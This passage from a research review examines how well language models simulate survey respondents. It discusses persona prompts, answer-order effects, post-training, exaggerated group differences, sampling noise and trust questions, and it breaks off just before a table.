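If a model has information about different groups, describing the respondent in more detail might help the model use it. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the US part of the World Values Survey. It compared prompts that were identical except for a persona with up to eight traits: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

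The personas made no significant difference overall. Llama 2 13B chose the respondent's actual answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. For Qwen3 4B the figures were 39.1% and 39.8%. Random guessing would score 27.3%.

Accuracy changed more in some small groups than it did overall. With a persona, Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39% to 31%, and Qwen's fell from 38% to 36%. For the 45 respondents with the least education, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in both models. For other groups, accuracy rose in one model and fell in the other. Chance can easily produce such changes in groups this small, especially as the researchers ran each prompt only once.

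Personas had little effect on accuracy for the larger minority groups. Both models were least accurate for Black respondents, with or without a persona. Adding one slightly narrowed the gap between Black and White respondents, from 4.3 to 3.4 points in Llama and from 5.1 to 3.9 in Qwen. The results show that personas can't be relied on to improve simulations of minority groups, but not that they generally make those simulations worse.

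The models were small, and one dates from 2023. The study didn't measure how well a conventional statistical model could predict the answers from the same eight traits. If the traits only weakly predict a person's values, even an ideal model would gain little from them.

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in newer models, including the much larger Qwen3 235B. They simulated 100 World Values Survey respondents on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. They tried asking the model for an answer directly, having it reason step by step, and using their own method, ClaimSim. For each of a respondent's traits, ClaimSim has the model write five claims about the question and summarise where they agree and conflict. The model then answers with these summaries in its context.

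On half of the questions, the models' claims were on the same side regardless of the person's traits. For example, the claims always favored the government's right to use video surveillance in public places. The claims varied on every question about religion, but on only 15% of those about politics.

Conflicting claims didn't always help. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s, agreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. With step-by-step reasoning, the model answered "strongly disagree" for him. ClaimSim produced a claim that boys benefit more from university, but the model still answered "disagree".

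No method predicted individuals' exact answers much better than guessing. ClaimSim gave more varied answers, but it came closest to the real distribution in only five of the nine combinations of model and topic. Yu and colleagues attribute the models' fixed viewpoints to training on human preferences. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but they tested no base models, so they can't rule out that the models already had these viewpoints before post-training.

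Demographic personas also leave out much of what distinguishes one person from another. Ahnert and colleagues used a conventional statistical model to find the 2016 US voters whose choices were hardest to predict. These voters included a strong Republican in Texas who voted for Hillary Clinton and a strong Democrat in California who voted for Donald Trump. Nothing in the persona prompt would indicate that they had broken with their party.

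### Option order, labels and answer format

The order and labels of the answer options can change a model's answer even when the question and persona stay the same. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They used no personas and measured the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. Every model had a substantial bias towards the option labelled "A", and small models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question.

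The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many option orders. A model that always picks "A" would have equal shares for all the answers, because each answer appears under "A" equally often. The base models gave nearly equal shares even when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but this didn't consistently bring them closer to the census. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

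This creates a problem for studies of whose opinions a model shares. A model whose answers are nearly even will seem most similar to whichever groups are most evenly divided. In Pew's opinion surveys, these included people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. People over 65 were the least evenly divided age group, and widowed people were the least evenly divided marital-status group. Earlier research had found that models represented both groups poorly. *Speak vs. Know* reports a similar case in which, with no country named in the prompt, one model's stated percentages resembled Mongolian opinion more closely than that of almost any other country, because Mongolians' answers were nearly evenly spread.

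Ahnert and colleagues found that forcing the model to write one of the valid options was generally best for predicting individuals, while having it state percentages and averaging them over the simulated respondents worked well for groups. Reading the probability of the first token was usually among the worst methods. Stated percentages reduced the error for groups by about 22 and 30 points compared with first-token probability in two German election surveys. In an American election survey, the reduction was only 3 points and not statistically significant.

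The researchers also reversed the options and switched between letters and full text to see whether the models' answers stayed the same. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write a valid option. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, it was no higher than 0.34 with any method. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, however, since a model could give the majority's answer every time.

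Having the models reason before answering did not consistently help. All ten models were post-trained, so these results don't show that token probabilities are a poor choice for base models.

### What the experiments establish about cause

The best-supported explanation is that post-training removes some opinions a model could previously express. Lyman and colleagues found that dislike disappeared even when the prompt specified it, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that simulated answers became less varied and less accurate in all three pairs of models. Neither experiment shows which stage of post-training is responsible. Low temperature alone does not explain the problem, because post-trained models' token probabilities are already too concentrated, and raising the temperature to 1.5 did not solve it.

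Post-training can't be the whole cause either, since the base models also made large errors and understated the differences between groups. Answer format accounts for some of the errors reported for both base and post-trained models. None of these experiments changed the pretraining text, so they can't show how much of the remaining error comes from what outsiders write about a group or from a shortage of text by its members.

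It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable models. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested only small models, and most of those in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study date from 2023 or earlier. Meister and colleagues used GPT-4 and others of its generation. The largest model compared before and after post-training had 70 billion parameters in Lyman and colleagues' study and 32 billion in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study. Companies don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outside researchers can't make the same comparison with them. Grief-Albert and colleagues did ask Claude Opus 4.6 to state percentages, and its average Wasserstein distance of 0.267 was lower than that of any open model they tested. They did not test whether it was also better at answering as the people it described.

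## Comparisons with national surveys, group by group

Pollsters can compare a model's answers with those of a national survey, group by group, even though they usually can't change how the model was trained. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) made this comparison for three leading models, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Persona prompts defined the groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

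The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than a baseline that gave every group the whole survey's average answer. Across all questions, the models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

A model can do worse than this baseline and still have some correct information about the groups. Suppose that 55% of one group and 65% of another agree with a statement, and the survey average is 60%. The baseline is off by 5 points for each group. A model that estimates 45% and 75% gets the direction right but is off by 10 points for each. If a model has the correct average and direction, it does worse than the baseline whenever it more than doubles the real differences between the groups. The baseline can't replace a survey, because calculating it requires the survey's results.

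The models exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some questions, and on others they understated or erased real differences between groups in access to services and other everyday experiences. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore can't fix the problem by shrinking every simulated difference by the same amount.

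Earlier studies had found that accuracy varied between groups. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' opinions with those of US demographic groups. According to a summary in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), models' default answers represented adults aged 65 or older especially poorly. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly, though this test did not include age groups. Shor and colleagues note that Mormons and widowed people were also among the worst-matched groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these rankings partly reflect how divided opinion is within each group.

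Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a national sample to study opinions about global warming. They gave the models a demographic backstory and other information about each person. Neumann and colleagues classed the results as mixed in a literature review.

### Party stereotypes and rare combinations of traits

Shor and colleagues compared models' answers with those of more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. The 30 policy questions covered abortion, the environment, guns and policing, health care, immigration and trade. Their January 2026 draft is unfinished. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list about 30.

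The best model gave the same answer as the real person 72% of the time, and its proportionate reduction in error was 0.35, which together imply that the baseline was right about 57% of the time. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough for the researchers to predict that future models would solve the problem.

The researchers fitted one statistical model to the human answers and another to the simulated ones to find out which traits influenced each. The simulated answers depended heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that the language models used other traits accurately. The researchers also estimated each person's position on a single political scale from their answers. By these estimates, 26 of 27 language models placed Democrats and Republicans further apart than they really were.

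Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 and 20. Smith also found especially large errors for Republicans in Pew's digital twins. Republicans are a large group, so a shortage of people like them can't explain these errors.

The researchers tested rarer combinations of traits only with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows some of the results:

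| Group | Respondents | Average error | Questions with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 points | 24 of 30 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 27 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 15 of 30 |

The error for all respondents combined is smaller than the error for any group in the table, which suggests that errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

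Shor and colleagues conclude that performance is substantially worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. This holds in the last column, where the model did no better than chance for that group. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. The two measures may differ because Black Republicans were more evenly divided, so an error of the same size more often put the majority on the wrong side. Average error differed more between the parties than between Black and White Republicans.

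### Is simulation most useful for hard-to-reach groups?

Shor and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim, which they attribute to earlier studies and the popular media, that simulation may be most useful for hard-to-reach groups. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) supports simulation but makes a more limited claim, that "it is feasible to survey the opinions of a sub-group" using only that group's demographic make-up. The method draws simulated people from the group's overall distribution of traits, so it needs no records of individuals. It produced 5,441 answers in an hour for $0.70. The paper recommends it for preliminary testing before a real survey and states that models can't entirely replace human respondents.

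The low cost of simulation matters most when the alternative is no data, but even a very small survey can be more accurate than a poor simulation. If a group is evenly divided on a question, asking five randomly chosen members gives an average error of about 19 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error for Black Republicans was 27 points. Finding five members at random may be difficult, but it is much easier than finding the hundreds needed for a precise estimate.

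Simulation is easier to justify when the alternative is asking one person to speak for a group. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which models estimate a group's judgement better than human annotators, including members of the group. The paper is about data labelling, where a project may have only a few annotators, but the statistical reason applies generally. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, one member's rating will typically miss the group's average by about 0.8. A model that is always off by 0.5 would do better, but the average of ten randomly chosen members would miss by only about 0.25.

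### The same facts in a different order

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of a persona's traits matters. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo descriptions of 200 respondents with the traits in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. On 13 of the 30 questions, estimates of support varied by at least 10 percentage points. The largest range was for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

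These ranges run from the lowest to the highest of 100 results. The standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points, so most orders gave estimates that were much closer together. The draft also doesn't compare these results with repeated runs in the same order, which would show how much of the variation was random.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* makes a similar comparison for two newer models, but it reversed the order of the answer options instead of the traits. On US questions, this changed 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Rewriting the list of traits as a sentence changed about 9%. Repeating an identical prompt changed only 1% and 3%, respectively, so format still affected these models' answers.

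### Verasight's comparisons with its own polls

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published its own tests of simulation. It has a commercial interest in showing that simulation works badly, and it chose the questions and prompts. Its results are still useful because they include percentages for particular groups.

In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) simulated the 1,500 American adults in a June 2025 Verasight poll, using personas that included age, gender, race, education, income, location, ideology and party. On approval of Donald Trump, the average error for the whole sample ranged from 4 points for the best OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to 23 for the worst.

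The best model's average error across racial and age groups was 8 points. It estimated that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, when the real figure was 70%. Among respondents whose race was listed as "other", it estimated 40%, when the real figure was 60%. For Hispanic respondents, the error was 4 points.

The model did worse on a housing question that was too recent to be in its training data and on which opinion did not divide neatly by party. In the poll, 28% wanted to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, 43% wanted to keep the rules, and 29% didn't know. The simulated figures were 59%, 41% and 0%, which put the wrong side ahead and left out the undecided.

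In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tried to improve these results by using GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and by adding records of whether each person had voted and their opinion of Trump's tariffs. The extra information didn't reliably help. One configuration came within a point of the poll on voting intentions for Congress but was the least accurate on approval of Trump. Even with GPT-5 and all the added information, the error was 11.3 points on whether to deport undocumented immigrants or give them legal status.

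Verasight is less consistent about how large its errors for groups were. Morris and colleagues write that these errors were larger than those for the whole sample, but give no figures for the new models. They put the average error for groups in the first study at more than 10 points, although Morris had reported 8. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* mentions errors of up to 30 points for small groups in the same study.

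### How much demographics explain

The most direct test of exaggeration compares how well a trait predicts people's answers with how well it predicts the model's. *When Synthetic Users Fail* uses a measure called eta-squared, written η²:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

A value of 0 means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 means that the group determines the answer.

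The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real opinions about gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in simulated ones. Among real respondents, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

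The other measures gave similar results. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the US questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. The model also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but the model put them 74 points apart. More capable models exaggerated these gaps at least as much as smaller ones.

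However, chance may explain part of the typical exaggeration. The human figures came from the full surveys, and the simulated ones from only about 100 people per question. Small samples make unrelated traits look predictive. With 100 people in seven groups, η² averages about 6% even if the groups don't differ at all. The median excess in η² on the US questions was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

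Chance also inflates the gap between the highest and lowest groups. If the 100 people were divided evenly among seven groups, and half of every group truly agreed, chance alone would put the highest and lowest groups about 36 points apart on average. The effect would be smaller for a model whose answers vary little within groups. The paper's bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the simulated respondents, show uncertainty but don't remove this upward bias. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for an η² of 67%, or for the 74-point gap, whose interval runs from 60 to 86 points.

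The study also tested whether the models could predict individuals' answers. On the US questions, a simple table of the most common answers among people with similar traits was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model only tied with it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models scored between 17% and 25% when they chose a single answer. The models did better on overall opinion, and when they stated probabilities instead, their estimates for the US population came close to the real distribution of answers.

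### How one model can flatten and exaggerate

A model can both flatten groups and exaggerate the differences between them by giving each persona the most common answer in its group.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that gives each respondent their group's majority answer will have everyone in the first group support the policy and everyone in the second oppose it. This removes all disagreement within both groups and increases the gap between them from 20 points to 100.

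The same rule can also hide a difference. If 90% of one group and 60% of another support the policy, the model answers "support" for everyone, and the 30-point gap disappears. This may be one reason Ratto found that models exaggerated differences on some topics and understated them on others. Real models usually follow the rule only partly, but the effect is similar whenever their answers are too concentrated.

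Concentrated answers can't explain every error, though. In Verasight's poll, 60% of respondents of "other" race disapproved of Trump, but GPT-4o mini put the figure at 40%. Overstating the majority would have produced a figure above 60%, so the model was wrong about the group's typical opinion as well as its variety.

Flattening also raises η², even if the gap between the groups stays the same, because it reduces the variance within each group. The table illustrates this with two equal-sized groups that answer on a five-point scale.

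| Simulation | Variance within each group | Gap between averages | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Flattens only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Exaggerates only | 1.0 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Does both | 0.4 | 1.6 | 62% |

A high η² therefore shows that the model treats a trait as too predictive, but not whether the variance within groups is too small or the gap between them is too large. Researchers need to report both measures separately.

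Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite problem, in which models make groups look more alike than they are. They tested 14 models on a Pew survey about economic inequality, and 11 of them on an international survey about national identity and citizenship. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin.

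These results are compatible with *When Synthetic Users Fail*, partly because the two studies looked for different errors. Wang, Shan and Ku examined pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points, so they could find missing differences but not invented ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* also counted cases where people barely differed but the model showed a large gap. The prompts differed too. Wang, Shan and Ku gave the models eight of each person's earlier answers, which may have reduced the influence of demographic traits. Their main analysis also used the probabilities of all the answer options, while many of the other study's results came from single answers. Yu and colleagues also found models that often kept the same viewpoint whatever the person's traits.

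Wang, Shan and Ku also tested where the simulated differences came from. They kept each person's earlier answers in the prompt but replaced the demographic profile with that of a randomly chosen respondent. Sorting the simulated answers by the profile in the prompt showed more group differences than sorting them by the person's real traits. The models were responding more to the demographic label than to the individual. A simulated sample can therefore reproduce a well-known difference between groups without accurately representing the people in them.

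### How much could be sampling noise

Even a perfect simulation would differ somewhat from a human survey, because the survey includes only some members of each group. If a share p of a group gives an answer and the survey includes n members, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that. The table applies this to a group evenly divided on a question, assuming a simple random sample. Weighting the survey would usually make the errors larger.

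| Group members in the survey | Margin of error | Average error of a perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 121 | 8.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 45 | 14.6 points | 5.9 points |

Sampling noise explains little of the largest errors. The squares of independent errors add, so removing a typical noise of 3.6 points from the 26.9-point error for Black Republicans still leaves about 26.7. Noise has more effect on the number of majorities the model gets right. With only 121 respondents, the survey may show the wrong majority on questions where Black Republicans are closely divided.

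Morris doesn't give the size of each group in Verasight's poll. If 12% of the 1,500 respondents were Black, the margin of error for their 70% disapproval would be about 7 points, less than half of the model's 15-point error. If there were 250 Hispanic respondents, the margin would be about 6 points, so the model's 4-point error for that group could easily be due to chance.

Differences between groups are harder to measure. If two groups of 200 people are each split about evenly on a question, the margin of error for the gap between them is about 10 points. If a survey shows a gap of 6 points and a model shows 12, that single question provides little evidence that the model exaggerates the gap.

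Wang, Shan and Ku reduced this problem by counting a human difference only if it was at least 5 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. This left 1,281 comparisons in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the international one. But a modest difference is more likely to meet these criteria if chance has made it look larger in the survey, so an accurate model would seem to understate the selected differences slightly.

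Noise can also make a model look less accurate for minorities than for everyone else. As the table shows, a perfect simulation would miss the survey's figure by about 6 points in a group of 45 people but only 1 point in a group of 1,500. This could explain part of the lower accuracy that Ratto found for ethnic minorities. It explains the results less well for people with less education or lower incomes, who usually make up a large part of a national survey. Noise also can't easily explain why the models did worse than the group-average baseline, because Ratto compared both with the same human answers.

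## Trust in institutions, other sensitive questions and extreme answers

Trust in institutions is a good test of whether a question's subject makes simulation harder, because it is sensitive in some countries and many people give strong answers. Studies seem to disagree about how well models simulate trust, mainly because some compare countries, some national percentages and some individuals.

### Country averages in the European Social Survey

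In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples across Europe. The study covered 30 countries and 42 questions. Seven were about trust in the police, the legal system, the national parliament, politicians, political parties, the European Parliament and the United Nations. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as 685 real respondents from each country. Each persona gave 20 of the respondent's traits, including country, age, education, income and left–right position.

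For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the 30 real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and a negative correlation means the model tends to rank the countries backwards. Qwen did better than Llama, with a median correlation of 0.44 across the questions. Its correlations for trust in the police, the national parliament and the legal system were all close to 0.80.

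A correlation can be high even if the simulated averages are too close together or too high. Across all 42 questions, Qwen's country averages typically varied only 28% as much as the real ones. If real averages for trust ranged from 3 to 7 on a 0–10 scale, the simulated ones would span only about 1 point. Qwen's answers were also too high on average in every country, from 0.36 points too high in Finland to 1.40 in Bulgaria. A researcher could use such a sample to guess which of two countries trusts its police more, but not to estimate the level of trust in either country.

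### Naming the country and labelling the scale

Nearly all of Qwen's success in ranking countries came from the country's name. When the persona gave only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and a prompt with only the country also scored 0.52. The full persona scored slightly lower, and adding political or socioeconomic traits to the short persona lowered the correlation.

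Wang also gave every respondent the name of a wrong country. On questions with an ordinary scale, this reduced the median correlation from 0.56 to 0.34, below the 0.40 that Qwen scored with no country name. Qwen was clearly using the name, but the experiment doesn't show what Qwen associated with it. Either knowledge of surveys or national stereotypes could produce a roughly correct ranking. The score without a name was above zero partly because other traits, such as the type of school qualification, hinted at the country.

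The direction of the scale had a large effect. For most questions, the prompt gave only a range of numbers, such as 1–5, with no explanation of what the ends meant. On 13 questions the scale was reversed, so a low number meant more of what the question asked about. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 10 of these. The two worst results were for questions about the freedom of gay and lesbian people to live as they choose (−0.82) and adoption by same-sex couples (−0.73). A researcher who didn't check the scale might have blamed these errors on the sensitive subject.

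When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions, the median correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.65. Naming the country had previously made the ranking worse on nearly all the reversed questions, but with the labels it improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 in the main comparison. Llama showed a similar pattern.

These results make it harder to compare subjects, because scale direction alone accounts for 66% of the variation in correlation across questions. Wang suggests that models do well on trust because people write a lot about it, and badly on health, household income and safety after dark because there is less public discussion of how countries compare. But the health, income and safety questions all had reversed scales and none of the trust questions did, which could explain the poor results. The subject may still matter somewhat, since the best trust questions scored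 well above the median for questions with an ordinary scale.

### Individuals and neighbouring countries

Neither model could predict which people within a country trusted its institutions. Across all questions, the median correlation between real and simulated answers within a country was at most 0.028 for any combination of model and prompt. Correlations were higher for the trust questions than for most others, but they averaged only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.02 or less with Llama. A correlation of 0.07 means the simulated answers accounted for about half a percent of the variation between people.

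A conventional statistical model that used age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached a median of 0.21 across all questions. It had the advantage of learning from the human answers, but the comparison shows that these traits contained information the language models didn't use. When Wang ran the same simulation twice, about 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random.

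Wang also tested a group-average baseline that predicted each country's average from those of its neighbours. It ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did when given only the country's name, with a median correlation of 0.55. It estimated the averages themselves much more accurately than Qwen did with full personas. Its typical error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with Qwen's 18.0%, or about half a point instead of nearly two on a 0–10 scale. It was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

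The baseline requires survey results from neighbouring countries, so a simulation could still be useful where none exist. Larger models might also do better than the two Wang tested.

### High scores on trust in Chile

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, answered as the 1,482 respondents to a 2024 Chilean survey. Ten of the 16 questions were about trust in institutions, and the paper's summary describes performance on these as excellent, with accuracy and F1 scores above 0.90. An F1 score combines how often a model is right when it predicts an answer with the share of people who gave that answer that it correctly identifies.

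In the detailed results, only trust in political parties scored above 0.90. Three of the models had identical scores on this question, with an accuracy of 0.940 and an F1 of 0.911. These are the scores that a model would get by answering "distrust" for everyone. If a share p of respondents distrust an institution, a constant "distrust" answer has an accuracy of p. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each answer is, is

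F1 = 2p² / (1 + p).

For p = 0.94, this gives 0.911. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also had the same two scores for trust in Congress, 0.893 and 0.842, which match the formula. The models almost certainly predicted the same answer for every respondent on each of these questions. The proportionate reduction in error is therefore 0, as in the earlier example of a model that predicts "agree" when 90% of people agree.

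Giving the same answer for every respondent is accurate only where nearly everyone distrusts the institution. *CEP* (2024), an article in the newspaper El Sur, gives the survey's results for several institutions. The table compares these results with the highest accuracy that González-Bustamante and colleagues report. The third column shows maximum values because some people may not have answered.

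| Institution | Share who trust it | Most that a constant "distrust" could get right | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | 4% | 96% | 94% |
| Congress | 8% | 92% | 89% |
| Television | 14% | 86% | 82% |
| Radio | 45% | 55% | Not in the top 15 results |
| Armed forces | 51% | 49% | Not in the top 15 results |
| Police | 57% | 43% | Not in the top 15 results |

The models are therefore most accurate for institutions that few Chileans trust. On a question about the state of the economy, where opinion was more divided, 13 models were right only 44% to 55% of the time.

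The scores are also weak evidence of how well models reproduce extreme responses. The survey offered four answers: a lot of trust, a fair amount, little and none. *Encuesta CEP 92* (2024), by Centro de Estudios Públicos, the research institute that ran the survey, combines the first two into a single figure for trust. A constant answer could hardly be right 94% of the time unless the researchers had also combined "little" and "none". If so, a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing little trust from none.

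In Chile, only a minority trust political parties, and their opinion seems to be missing from three of the four simulated samples. González-Bustamante and colleagues looked for bias between groups using GPT-4o mini and found no significant difference by sex or between urban and rural areas, and slightly better scores for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest group. But when a model gives everyone the same answer, its score for a group depends only on how many members of the group hold that view.

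### Harmlessness bias

On questions about race, gender and sexuality, one answer often seems less offensive than the others. *Random Silicon Sampling* found signs in 2024 that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured such answers. The model simulated 5,441 respondents answering ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, and it matched the real distribution on only one, about income inequality. Of the simulated respondents, 90% said growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better place to live. When asked whether it is better for a family if the man works and the woman stays at home, 96% said it makes no difference.

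The errors were larger for Black respondents than for White ones:

| Opinion | White: survey | White: simulated | Black: survey | Black: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity makes the country better | 54% | 87% | 55% | 98% |
| Approves of same-sex marriage | 70% | 77% | 57% | 96% |

On same-sex marriage, the simulation also reversed the difference between the groups. In the survey, White respondents were 13 points more likely than Black respondents to approve, but in the simulation they were 18 points less likely.

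The paper suggests that OpenAI's training against harmful output caused this harmlessness bias, and that the bias is stronger for some groups. Party stereotypes could also explain the difference between groups. Most Black Americans lean Democratic, and 99.96% of the simulated Democrats voted for Joe Biden. If GPT-3.5 also gave nearly all Democrats the standard liberal view of marriage, Black respondents would seem almost unanimous even if the harmlessness bias were no stronger for them. The paper didn't test these explanations separately.

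Lyman and colleagues' later experiments support the idea that post-training makes models less willing to express hostility, but this doesn't mean that models are always too favourable to minorities.

Arif Khan and colleagues found the opposite when they studied stereotypes. They compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of traits such as race, gender and sexuality. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively. The average Wasserstein distance between the models' and people's ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the typical distance between people's ratings of different traits.

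The difference may come from the questions used in each study. A model answering as a persona can give an inoffensive opinion on diversity, while a model rating a group may repeat common stereotypes about it. A researcher who assumed that models always err in favor of minorities, and corrected for that, would worsen the errors in the stereotype ratings.

### Lost variation in feelings towards groups

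Simulated answers can lack strong feelings even when their averages are close to the real ones. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They generated about 30 simulated answers for each person and compared ratings of 11 groups on a feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

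All the simulated averages were within one standard deviation of the human ones, though this is a lenient test. The simulated answers varied much less than people's did, especially for racial and religious groups. Simulated partisans were also too extreme. For example, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. Errors in partisans' average ratings of parties and ideological groups were often 10 to 20 points.

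Such errors could lead researchers to survey too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a survey would need to detect that the gap between partisans' feelings towards their own party and the other party had widened since 2012. The human answers showed an increase of 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. The simulated answers showed an increase of 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a survey would need 129 people according to the human figures, but only 16 according to the simulated ones. A survey of 16 real people would have about a 15% chance of detecting it.

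The simulation also misrepresented who holds which feelings. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how ratings differ by traits such as age or income among people who are otherwise similar. 48% of the estimates from simulated data differed significantly from the human ones. In about a third of these cases, the effect went in the opposite direction, so a trait associated with warmer feelings among real people could be associated with colder ones in the simulation.

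Updates to a model may also change its extreme answers. Bisbee and colleagues ran a shorter prompt in April, June and July 2023. In the lines they fitted to the results, a rating of 0 in April corresponded to about 5 in June and 19 in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. Some of the change could come from greater randomness in the July answers, which would also pull the fitted line towards the middle.

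### Answer options that nobody chooses

A simulated sample can leave out some answers entirely. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* tested this on questions that let people choose several options from a list. The main analysis used two American questions and one German one, with samples of up to 500 simulated people. In 66 of the 128 pairings of an option with a model, no simulated respondent chose the option.

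Some of the missing answers were common among real people. Two of five models produced no simulated Americans who had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of survey respondents had. When simulated Germans named the most important issues facing their country, none mentioned immigration with two of the three models, though 23% of real respondents did.

Chance can explain some of these gaps but not the largest ones. The 500 personas contained only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions, and a model tends to give nearly the same answer whenever a description is repeated. If each of 57 descriptions independently had a 3.9% chance of producing a crime victim, the chance of getting none would be about 10%. For emergency room visits, it would be less than one in a million.

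Most of the empty options disappeared when the model stated how likely each persona was to choose each option. In the main analysis, every option then had an average probability above zero, partly because even a 1% probability counts as more than zero. The average error also fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points on the two American questions. On the German question, which allowed at most two choices, the probabilities from two models added up to far more than two choices per person. Their errors were larger until the researcher rescaled the probabilities.

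Asking the model directly for the percentages, without personas, also worked better than having simulated people choose options, with an average error of 6.3 points instead of 12.4. But on unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups, neither the personas nor the direct question was more accurate than using the national percentages. The paper's author works for a company with a commercial interest in simulated samples, so these results go against that interest.

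These questions were about experiences, activities and priorities, so they don't directly show what happens at the ends of an attitude scale. A model would produce the emergency room result if it gave each persona the most likely answer and fewer than half of every demographic group had visited an emergency room.

### Missing extremes and uniform partisans

Models can choose the extreme answers on a scale too rarely for one group and too often for another. Both errors can happen when a model gives too much weight to a group's most common answer.

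The table shows two hypothetical groups on a five-point scale. The simulated shares are the real ones squared and rescaled, as happens at a temperature of 0.5.

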